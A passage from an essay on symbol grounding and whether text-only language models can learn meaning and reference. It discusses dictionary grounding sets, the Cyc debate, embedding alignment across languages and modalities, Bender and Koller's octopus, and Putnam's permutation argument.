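| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The two larger figures in the last column are close to the minimum but may not equal it, even after several days of computation. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their editors meant to define everything with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words. The team found that the editors had not kept to this rule, although fewer than 500 words would have been enough.

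Each kernel has a large core, whose words lead to one another through definitions that use no words from outside it. Many small clusters called satellites surround the core. In the toy dictionary, "alive" and "animal" are the core, and "snake" and "fang" are a satellite. A smallest grounding set includes words from both the core and the satellites.

On average, people learn core words earliest and use them most often. Satellite words come next on both measures, followed by the rest of the dictionary. The 2008 paper had suggested that grounding words should also be more concrete, since people can learn concrete words by looking and touching. Satellite words are indeed more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, but core words are not. The differences are modest, and those in concreteness and the age at which people learn the words shrink considerably after allowing for how common the words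 are.

The study gives some support to the limited claim that grounding a few hundred well-chosen words by means other than definitions would be enough for a system to learn the rest of a small dictionary without circularity. The system could then, in principle, have words for most things without having experienced them.

But a reader can break the circles without learning what the words refer to. The 2008 paper's 15-word toy dictionary defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit". Under the paper's calculation, a reader who knows "red" and "fruit" counts as having learned both words, though she could not tell an apple from a tomato. The dictionary's smallest grounding set must also include "not", "or" and "thing", because each is defined only by itself, even though nobody can point to an example of "or". The later study excluded such grammatical words but still chose words for their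 place in the network, whether or not anyone could learn them through the senses.

The calculation also ignores word order and uses only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) notes the second limitation and adds that many dictionary networks are too large to solve in a reasonable time. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call it "almost certainly false" that people first ground one minimal set and then learn everything else from definitions. They expect people to keep combining experience with explanation throughout their lives.

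The dictionary study cannot settle whether a text-only model can do without any words grounded in this way. It assumes that readers learn a new word only from a definition whose words they already know, but language models learn mostly from how writers use words.

### Four hard cases

The table applies these notions to a thermostat, the early language program SHRDLU, a model trained on captioned pictures, and a man who overheard the word "taipan" and knows only that it is a kind of snake. Communicative grounding has no row because it describes a conversation rather than a single system.

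| Notion | Thermostat | SHRDLU | Captioning model | "Taipan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | Arguably, to temperature | At most to virtual blocks | Depends on its training | Yes, through other speakers |
| Sensorimotor (link to sensory states) | No words to link | No | Yes | No |
| Relational | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic | No | Yes | Debatable | One fact |
| Harnad's account | No words to ground | No | Partly | Partly |

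A thermostat contains a part that changes with the temperature, such as a metal strip that bends. Manufacturers use the part because it carries information about the temperature. If their choice counts as selection, the thermostat comes close to meeting both conditions for referential grounding. Wojciech Kryszak raises a similar objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asking how their account excludes a PID controller, a device that keeps a machine on target by measuring and correcting errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this consequence, since they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. But then referential grounding amounts to much less than the nurse's understanding of "snakebite".

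Harnad points out that we can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the device contains no statement of that rule. It has no symbols, so the symbol grounding problem does not arise for it.

Terry Winograd developed the symbolic program SHRDLU at MIT in 1968 to follow instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it used one set of rules to analyse the sentence, another to work out facts such as where a block was after a move, and a third to change the simulation. An explicit axiom prevented two blocks from occupying the same place.

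Within the simulation, SHRDLU's word "block" leads the program to the right object, and moving the object changes the program's answers. This looks like reference to virtual blocks, although Winograd set up the connection by hand. But the virtual blocks are data in the computer, and nothing connects them to physical blocks. To make SHRDLU control a robot arm at a table of real blocks, someone would still have to build the part that recognises a block, which is the part Harnad's theory is about.

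The captioning model can recognise blocks, at least in pictures. Matching pictures and captions have nearby embeddings, so its word "horse" is linked to visual input. Coelho Mollo and Millière still leave open whether such a model's words refer to things in the world, because a model that receives pixels may represent only patterns in pixels unless it has the right learning history. On Harnad's account, the model has learned something like identification, but it would fail T3 because it cannot feed a horse or get out of its way. The corrections it received in training came from captions that people wrote. A child also learns "horse" partly by being told which animals are horses, but can get feedback from the horse as well.

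The man who has overheard "taipan" has no sensory connection to taipans, and his only definition, "some kind of snake", fits thousands of species, so he could not pick one out in a zoo. Yet if he asks where taipans live, he is asking about taipans, and "Australia and New Guinea" is a correct answer. His word seems to have borrowed reference, meaning that it refers to taipans through a chain of speakers leading back to people who have dealt with the snakes. On Harnad's account, his word "snake" is grounded, but the account does not explain why his question is about one particular kind of snake.

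Grounded words can also fail to refer to anything. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues invent the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. They consider its definition as well grounded as that of "apple", since a reader can know every word in it from experience. The word therefore has indirect grounding in Harnad's sense, even though peekaboo-unicorns presumably don't exist.

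## Whether meaning survives when the names are scrambled

A database with the entry "snakes are reptiles" seems to contain knowledge about snakes, partly because readers see the English word and think of the animals. Two tests from a long argument over hand-built databases are meant to separate the meaning readers supply from the meaning the database contains.

### Renaming and deletion

The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed the renaming test in a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers then wrote facts as named symbols joined by named relations, so IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) stood for the fact that happiness is a state of mind. McDermott advised them to replace some names with gensyms, meaningless symbols generated by the programming language LISP, and see whether they still admired their work. He wrote that IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) "looks much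 more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) replaced all the names, which gave G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody can tell whether this is about happiness, apples or hamburgers, and nothing in the program can restore the English names.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposes a deletion test of whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A program that stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a single entry cannot recover the entry after it is erased, but a program that can add doesn't need to store it. The test is stricter when more is deleted. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it, but he was less sure he would notice the theorem if he forgot that it existed.

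One reader who objected to *Truly Part of You* memorises as little as possible and derives the rest. Such a person has few spare facts, so they may be unable to recover one they lose. Another reader answered that deriving things on demand is exactly how someone passes the deletion test. That is true of the derived facts, but the facts they are derived from still fail. Nobody can work out from general principles which snakes are venomous. A person who lost that knowledge, along with every book containing it, would have to study snakes again. For facts like this one, the deletion test checks whether a system has an independent channel, a source of feedback that does not pass through human records.

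The renaming test is less clear, because it could measure either whether an onlooker can still interpret the symbols or whether the program still works. Consistent renaming affects only the onlooker, since it never changes what a program computes. PageRank gives pages the same scores after they are renamed, and a database in which "happiness" becomes "G1072" yields the same conclusions under the new name.

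### The argument over Cyc

Cyc is a database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat and his team began writing by hand in 1984. In his talk *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat blamed AI's slow progress on the lack of "the millions of pieces of general knowledge we all share". He had earlier built Eurisko, a program that improved itself, and concluded from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He planned to enter facts by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading.

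Cyc passes the deletion test for some facts but not others. If it contains "snakes are reptiles" and "reptiles have backbones", it can restore a deleted entry saying that snakes have backbones. If someone deletes "snakes are reptiles" instead, a person will probably have to type it in again.

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in a blog post, *I Heart Cyc* (Hanson, 2008). He quoted Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, who wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI. They argued that researchers could get only so far by adjusting a program's architecture before someone had to supply the knowledge. Hanson thought no other source came close to Cyc in size, scope and integration. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. He conceded that Cyc seemed to hold only a small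 fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with the renaming test. He argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well after renaming. Cyc might still count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, he wrote, but "The rest of Cyc is bogus." He also complained that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, no decision theory and no way to sense or act.

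Hanson answered that conversation is a form of action. Replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random symbol would destroy their ability to converse, so it would be a terrible test of the knowledge behind the conversation. This is a good reply to the Deep Blue example. Deep Blue reported its moves as coordinates, and a person moved the pieces. If someone had scrambled the coordinates as well, Deep Blue would soon have made an illegal move, so it passes only if the test leaves its output unscrambled. Deep Blue does have one advantage over Cyc, because it contains the complete rules of chess. An onlooker who knew the game could work out the scrambled labels by watching which moves the program considered. Whether anyone could do the same for Cyc's "snake" depends on how much Cyc contains about snakes.

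Yudkowsky also argued that chimpanzees have brains far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even if it learns to hold up the three signs in order. Hanson pointed out that computers already do many things that chimpanzees cannot. He wrote that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to start from.

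Another reader compared knowledge to money. A dollar bill stops being money on an island where nobody has seen one, and strings of symbols likewise stop being knowledge when no system can use them. The reader also noted that people had written hundreds of books that could make a motivated student a strong amateur at the board game Go, but nobody had yet written a program that played at that level. Hanson replied that a program able to read human writing should be able to use Cyc even sooner, because Cyc is easier to parse. At least one reader was unwilling to assume this. Another observed that no independent project had imported Cyc in all its years of development, and concluded that it contained little of value. Somebody else suggested instead that no project had got far enough to need it.

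### What happened to the forecast

One commenter asked, apparently in disbelief, whether Yudkowsky expected an AI to skip curated databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Language models have since done almost exactly that. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, calls Yudkowsky "obviously right" about Cyc and notes that by 2011 Hanson had partly conceded, saying that Cyc might have too little information or the wrong format.

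Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year. Cyc never reached the stage where it would learn by reading. It was also hard to get more people to write entries. Stephen Reed, who managed a project to speed up data entry at Lenat's company Cycorp, recalled that outside experts could never use its tools to extend Cyc quickly without help from the company's engineers.

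Other projects may also have ignored Cyc for reasons unrelated to its quality. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that Cycorp restricted access and that the free version held only a small fraction of the whole. They add that it is still hard to translate knowledge from one formal language into another, as Hanson expected other projects to do. They still prefer hand-built knowledge for tasks such as income tax, where the rules are available and the answer has to be right. Cyc found some uses of this kind. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning to justify each choice.

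The success of language models supports Yudkowsky's verdict on Cyc more than it supports the renaming test. A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number. "Snake" might be number 27,415, and the model would learn just as well if the engineers shuffled the numbers before training. It therefore starts with no suggestive names, as Cyc would after McDermott's test. If meaningless symbols were enough to make a system useless, language models should have done no better than Cyc. Too little material and a limited ability to learn from it seem like better explanations of Cyc's failure.

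### A web of relations with one solution

One reader of Hanson's post questioned the renaming test, using an idea from cryptography. A short coded message can be decoded in many sensible ways, but beyond a certain length, the unicity distance, usually only one decoding makes sense. Scrambled facts might behave similarly. "The cat is on the mat" becomes "G1757 is in relation G1758 to G1759", which could equally be about a dog under a sofa. If the database also includes the shape of G1757's pupils, that rules out dogs. "Pupil" is scrambled too, but other entries may record that it is part of the eye and that eyes respond to light.

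A small food web shows how this could work. Suppose that hawks eat snakes, and snakes eat mice and frogs. With an arrow for "eats", the scrambled version is:

G1 → G2, G2 → G3, G2 → G4

Two of the 24 ways to assign the four names fit the arrows. G1 must be the hawk, because it eats something and nothing eats it, and G2 must be the snake. But G3 and G4 have identical positions, so the arrows don't show which one is the mouse.

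Now add the fact that mice eat grain:

G1 → G2, G2 → G3, G2 → G4, G3 → G5

This breaks the symmetry, because G3 eats something and G4 does not. G3 is therefore the mouse, G4 the frog and G5 the grain. Only one of the 120 possible assignments fits, so the names can be recovered, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim.

However, the solver already had a food web with names on it and knew that the arrow meant "eats". If the arrow meant "is the mother of", the same diagram would describe a family in which Ann is the mother of Beth, Beth of Carol and David, and Carol of Emma. A larger web would match fewer other situations by accident, though Hilary Putnam used his permutation argument to claim that no amount of structure could exclude every rival interpretation.

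A match also depends on what people wrote down. If whoever wrote the named web mistakenly believed that frogs eat the grain, the solver would find a perfect match and label the mouse "frog". If both webs came from people with that belief, the solver would assign the names correctly, but both webs would be wrong about frogs. Two descriptions can therefore match because both reflect the world or because the people who wrote them share habits and errors.

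### Two languages without a dictionary

Word vectors make it possible to try this puzzle with thousands of words. Given a short bilingual dictionary, a program can look for the rotation W that moves the English vectors as close as possible to their Italian translations:

minimise ‖WX − Y‖

The columns of X are the vectors for the English words in the dictionary, and the columns of Y are the vectors for their Italian translations. The rotation that best maps X onto Y is W = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. Rotation leaves the cosine between any two English word vectors unchanged, so it cannot create new similarities among them. The program then translates a new word by rotating its vector and taking the nearest Italian one.

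Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review methods that work without the dictionary. Guillaume Lample and his colleagues trained one program to distinguish rotated vectors from real vectors of the other language, and a second to adjust the rotation to make them harder to distinguish. When the first program could no longer tell them apart, the researchers treated the closest pairs of words as a makeshift dictionary and improved the rotation using the formula above. Some words, called "hubs", lie fairly close to many others by chance and so turn up as false translations. To correct for this, the researchers lowered a pair's score if either word was close to many words in the other language. The translations matched or beat those of methods with a dictionary on common language pairs such as English and Spanish.

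For each word, Mikel Artetxe and his colleagues sorted its similarities to all the other words in its language, which gives a profile that does not depend on any names. They used words with similar profiles across the two languages as their first guesses at translations. Ramidi and Scharp report that this worked even for English and Finnish.

The failures help to show where the match comes from. In 2018, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić retested Lample's method and found that its accuracy fell to about zero for English with Finnish or Estonian. Grammar probably explains some of this, since Finnish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. But Artetxe's method succeeded on Finnish, which suggests that the structure was there and Lample's method missed it. It is harder to explain by grammar why Lample's method also failed on English and Spanish,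 normally an easy pair, when the texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medical documents in the other.

A shared world is not enough for the method to work, because speakers of English and Spanish live in the same world even when it fails. People must also have written about similar things in similar proportions in both languages. Wikipedia, the usual training text, meets this condition unusually well because its editions cover many of the same topics and editors often translate articles between them.

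Some matches between languages cannot come from the things the words refer to, because those things don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and that the Portuguese word for dragon lies near *serpente* and *monstro*. Shared stories are enough to explain this match.

### Translating between models

In another part of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted that separate AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. He said that if two programs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language", even if they ran the same code. Rishi Jha and his colleagues tested something close to this in 2025 with vec2vec, a method that translates one model's embeddings of texts into another's without access to the texts, the first model, or any examples of the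 same text embedded by both models.

The method maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out. Training rewards translations that look like real embeddings from the target model and that return to their starting point when translated back. Ramidi and Scharp report that the cosine between a translated embedding and the target model's own embedding of the same text reached about 0.92. That number is hard to interpret alone, because in some models even unrelated texts have high cosines. Jha's team provided better evidence by using the translations to infer attributes of the hidden texts and partly reconstruct their wording.

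This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction, at least for models of this kind, and shows that relations among embeddings can identify what a text is about without any shared names. But both models learned from large amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same. The method should work just as well if all of that writing had been about an imaginary planet. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models share structure, but almost no evidence about whether that structure comes from the world or from the writers.

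### Text and images

Comparing a text model with a vision model is a better test, because a photograph of a snake does not come from text. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only shadows of real things.

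Their theoretical argument extends Levy and Goldberg's result about word counts. Suppose the world is a series of events, and photographs and sentences each record every event in their own way without losing anything. Snakes would then appear near grass as often in the photographs as in the sentences. Models that learn from how often things occur together would learn the same embeddings from either, apart from a rotation. Real writing does not fit this assumption well. People mention black sheep more often than their numbers warrant, because white ones are not worth remarking on. Ramidi and Scharp add that a lot of writing records no observation.

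The main experimental measure needs no rotation. Researchers take a set of captioned pictures and find each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model, and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model. If the two lists share three items, the score is 0.3. Huh's team found higher average scores for more capable language models, but the best was about 0.16. For about a thousand items the chance level is 0.01, so the models agree more than chance would predict, though most neighbours still differ.

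Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Several other measures compare all the embeddings at once, and the score expected by chance rises with the length of the embeddings. Larger models have longer embeddings, so they look more alike even when they are unrelated. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. For two models with 30 layers each, that means picking the highest of 900 scores, which may be high by chance.

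To correct for this, the team shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the score each time. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

corrected score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

With a threshold of 0.30, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.44 to 0.20. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared after this correction. The models still matched on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

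Later papers disagree about how far the match could go. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language embeddings. They trace this to the data and expect it to persist in larger models. They also find fewer failures in combined vision-language models whose components are better aligned, so the mismatch seems to have practical effects. Their result is compatible with shared neighbourhoods, since one embedding can be a badly distorted version of another and still keep the same items close together.

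*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about models that learn by predicting embeddings instead of words or pixels. If two kinds of data portray the same world, and the training pairs for each relate the same states of that world, models trained on them learn the same representation up to a rotation. A text model of this type with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. This suggests that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn shared structure. But the theorem assumes that text and pictures portray the same world, so it cannot be used to show that they do.

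*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still match vision models more closely, provided the captions are clean and informative. But the match is much weaker than between two models of the same kind of data. The dependence on captions calls for caution, because a good caption mentions what a person would notice in the picture.

A blind matching experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe comes closest to the food-web puzzle. Dominik Schnaus and his colleagues gave a program the similarities among categories of picture and the similarities among words, without telling it which word went with which category. On a small problem with ten categories, where they could check all 3,628,800 assignments, the program got up to 100% right. A version of the method that could handle larger problems classified 51.1% of images correctly on a standard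 test, where guessing would give 10%. Scrambled names can therefore be matched to pictures again using only these similarities, at least for some common categories.

People still took the photographs, and they photograph what interests them. Some vision models also learn from labels that people attach to images, which could introduce the structure of language. But Ramidi and Scharp cite evidence that vision models trained without labels matched word vectors better than models trained with them, the opposite of what we would expect if the labels produced the match.

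For smell, one side of the comparison contains no human judgements. In another study from the review, molecules with similar chemistry tended to have similar smell descriptions, which used words such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the chemistry could predict the descriptions with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People did not choose the molecules' structure, so some of this match must come from the world. However, the program had learned from molecules that already had descriptions, which made its task much easier than blind matching.

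## Whether text alone can fix what words refer to

Matching scrambled names to pictures requires both words and pictures, but a text-only model has only words. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no amount of text could teach such a model what the words mean. Their argument resembles Harnad's dictionary argument, but they apply it to neural language models, whereas Harnad had exempted neural networks in 1990.

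They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is whatever a speaker uses e to get across. Understanding an expression is working out i from e. The argument then runs:

1. Meaning relates forms to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. No learner can recover that relation from forms alone.
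4. So a language model does not learn meaning.

This definition of meaning is broader than reference to physical objects, because a communicative intent can concern a bank account or an imaginary world. It also goes beyond dictionary meaning. Someone who says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon" means that she was asked to slip a hand inside her coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates this to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, and speaker meaning, what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller claim that a model learns neither kind of meaning from text alone.

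### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

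O manages small talk well, because A and B chat in the evenings mainly for company and the replies need only be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't try the instructions. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may accept this, but according to Bender and Koller, the reply makes sense only because A supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

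Searle's room never fails in this way. Bender and Koller defend the prediction claim as well as the difference claim, holding that a system trained only on form would fail any sufficiently sensitive test. They argue that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O could also generalise, as language models do when they continue passages they have never seen.

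The bear question has not held up well as a test. Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers who retested Lample's translation method, later got decent advice on both bears and catapults from newer models. He also objected that these questions test experience more than language, since many fluent English speakers could not help with a catapult either. Bender and Koller cannot reply that a model has read what thousands of people wrote about bears while O has heard only two people chatting, because they state that the quantity of form makes no difference to their argument.

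Bender and Koller also give two narrower examples that depend less on general knowledge. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does. It then has to run a program and give the output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point, because the training data leave out what a model would need to pass them. The photograph test may be less hopeless than they assumed, because blind matching between words and pictures has succeeded on small problems.

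Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Infants in English-speaking homes picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. They conclude that children need joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show that a learner with vastly more text and no caregiver has to fail.

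### Meaning as a role among concepts

Some critics deny that meaning has to involve anything outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people understand terms with no obvious referent, such as "justice", and terms with no possible referent, such as "perpetual motion machine". They also argue that we would recognise postage stamps even if a country made them from clear glass or intelligent ants made them from pheromones. We would do so because their users would pay for them and attach them to letters to have them delivered. On conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, a concept's meaning lies mainly in such relations to other concepts.

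Logical symbols are the clearest case. Suppose a symbol ∗ combines with the symbols T and F as follows:

T ∗ T = T
T ∗ F = F
F ∗ T = F
F ∗ F = F

If T means "true" and F means "false", then ∗ means "and", and nobody needs to point to an example of "and" in the world.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach a model these roles because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. Mathematicians have also shown that measurements of a single quantity over time are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. To find out whether a model has learned the roles, Piantadosi and Hill would examine its internal states. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick also thinks the question calls for experiments on models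 rather than thought experiments alone.

The examples are weaker objections to Bender and Koller than they seem, because their definition of meaning allows for intents about abstract and imaginary things. A judge who says "justice" is trying to convey something about trials and sentences, even if nobody can point to justice. The real disagreement is over whether relations among concepts are enough when none of the concepts connects to anything else. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say they are not, since people's concepts get their roles partly through perception and social practice. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues similarly that even inferentialism, the theory that an expression's meaning lies in the inferences it supports, has to include the steps from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat" and from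 words to action.

Piantadosi and Hill accept some of this. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they expect perception and action to give machines the most human-like understanding. On this view, O's concept of a coconut is incomplete but not empty, as people's concept of water was before anyone knew its chemical composition. This does not settle what makes it a concept of coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill say the right relations allow a thinker to determine the reference, which Bender and Koller deny.

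### Clues inside the text

Other critics deny that the training data contain only form. Bender and Koller concede that some text carries more, such as Java code with unit tests, which are short checks in which programmers state what a piece of code should produce. After setting x to 3, for example, a programmer may write a line asserting that x equals 3. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Søgaard noticed that O can also tell when messages arrive, so it might learn something about the word "storm" or "winter" from the times when A and B use it.

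After chatbots learn to predict text, they are also trained on feedback from people. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that this training makes them participants in practices governed by norms. On Wittgenstein's view that meaning is use, their words would then have meaning. Floridi and colleagues reject this argument, replying that a participant has to give reasons, make commitments and answer for them. A program that adjusts its parameters after a low score has not accepted a reason for doing so.

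Bender and Koller make a different point about Wittgenstein, that the use that matters is use in the real world to communicate with real people, not the distribution of words in a collection of texts. Gubelmann's appeal to feedback partly meets this demand, because the feedback comes from people who react to what the model wrote. Floridi and colleagues also set a very high standard. A two-year-old who says "dog" cannot defend the claim or take responsibility for it, but few people would conclude that her word means nothing.

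### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the dispute over unit tests into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagine a learner with an ideal source of assertions. The learner can pick any two expressions and any context (the text before and after them) and ask whether the expressions have the same value there.

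Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. The learner emulates a language if it has two programs, μ and δ, that work together. The program μ can ask questions, and it turns each expression into a representation. The program δ cannot ask anything. It receives two representations and a context, and has to answer "yes" in exactly the right cases:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = yes

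This must hold for every context and for any two expressions valid in it. The learner is not told which language it is given, so the same two programs must also work for every language in the class under study.

Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for the class of strongly transparent languages, in which each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. A language of simple sums is an example, because "2+6" always has the value 8. To represent "2+2", μ goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as "2+2". The first match is "4", so μ outputs the position of "4" in the order. It outputs the same position for "1+3", so δ only has to check whether two positions are equal. The search always ends, because it reaches the original expression if nothing matches first.

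English is not strongly transparent, since "she" refers to different people in different sentences and "the adder" to different snakes. Ordinary programming languages aren't either, since x can be 3 in one program and 6 in another.

Their other main theorem shows that emulation is impossible for some classes of languages that lack strong transparency. The proof uses short programs that check whether a number n is less than a limit M. Each program states its own n, but M is the same throughout a language and unknown to the learner. M may also be infinite. The learner must determine in which programs the check is true.

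Suppose M is infinite, so the check is true for every n. The learner has to stop asking at some point. Suppose the largest n it asks about is 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But when n is 2,000, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the learner has to be wrong about one of the two languages.

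The theorem assumes that the learner must answer perfectly over an unlimited range of n. When the range is limited, the learner can find M by halving it with each question, as Merrill and colleagues point out. This takes about 20 questions if n never exceeds a million. The difficulty also has little to do with a lack of grounding, because a learner who could run the programs would still see results for only finitely many values of n and would fail for the same reason.

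The theorems do not settle the question for English. Strong transparency guarantees success, but a language without it may still be learnable. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they suspect a similar limit applies. They also leave open whether a learner could succeed if allowed some mistakes.

An appendix considers text by many authors with different beliefs. Suppose the source answers "same" whenever at least one author thinks two sentences have the same truth value. If two authors both think that sentences S and T are false, the source answers "same". If one of them then comes to believe T, the source still answers "same", because the other still thinks both sentences are false. But now somebody believes T and nobody believes S. A learner could not distinguish the two cases even with infinitely many such answers.

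The positive theorem does not establish reference either. A learner that emulates the language of sums can group "2+2", "1+3" and "4" together, but it represents all three as a position in a list of strings. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of identifying things in the real world, an ungrounded system plainly lacks it. They asked whether such a system could at least reproduce the relations among expressions.

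### Swapping the referents

Suppose a learner has all the relations among expressions, along with every true sentence. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, is meant to show that reference would still be open. Take a world with only two objects, an adder and a nurse, and a language with four words:

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
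|---|---|---|
| Ada | The adder | The nurse |
| Nora | The nurse | The adder |
| slithers | True of the adder only | True of the nurse only |
| bites | Holds only from the adder to the nurse | Holds only from the nurse to the adder |

"Ada slithers" is true on both interpretations, and "Nora slithers" is false on both. "Ada bites Nora" also stays true, because the swap reverses both what the names refer to and the direction of the relation. No sentence changes its truth value, so even a complete list of the true sentences cannot show which interpretation is correct.

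The method works for any number of objects. If I is the ordinary interpretation and π is any rearrangement of the objects, the new interpretation assigns π(I(a)) to each name a. It makes each predicate P true of exactly the objects π(x) for which x was in I(P). Then:

I(a) ∈ I(P) if and only if π(I(a)) ∈ π(I(P))

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do longer sentences made from them with words such as "and", "not" and "every".

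Even the symbol ∗ has a second interpretation, because its four rules describe "or" instead of "and" if T means "false" and F means "true". In the scrambled food web, Putnam's method would reinterpret the arrow as well as the names.

"Nora does not slither" is true on both interpretations, so pointing out that nurses don't slither does not rule out either one. Adding more sentences does not help, because the swap reinterprets those too.

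The argument casts doubt on human reference too. Everything the nurse says or believes about adders allows the same kind of swap, so if relations among sentences alone had to fix reference, her word "adder" would not definitely refer to adders. Most people think it does, and an obvious explanation is that adders caused her to learn and use the word. Putnam objected that "cause" is one more word with many possible interpretations. Defenders of causal theories answer that a causal link can fix reference whether or not anyone describes it.

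If they are right, the permutation argument gives no special reason to doubt language models. Without causal links, people's words lack definite reference too, and if causal links can fix reference, we need to ask which ones a model has.

Søgaard's main reply to the octopus argument faces the same question. He argues that text alone is probably enough to learn reference, because patterns of word use resemble the structure of what people perceive. He imagines a radio that listens to talk shows and has a one-pixel camera. The radio arranges colour words by the contexts in which people use them, then matches this arrangement to the colours its camera detects. He also mapped a vision model's embeddings of pictures onto a language model's embeddings of words. The right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates about two-thirds of the time.

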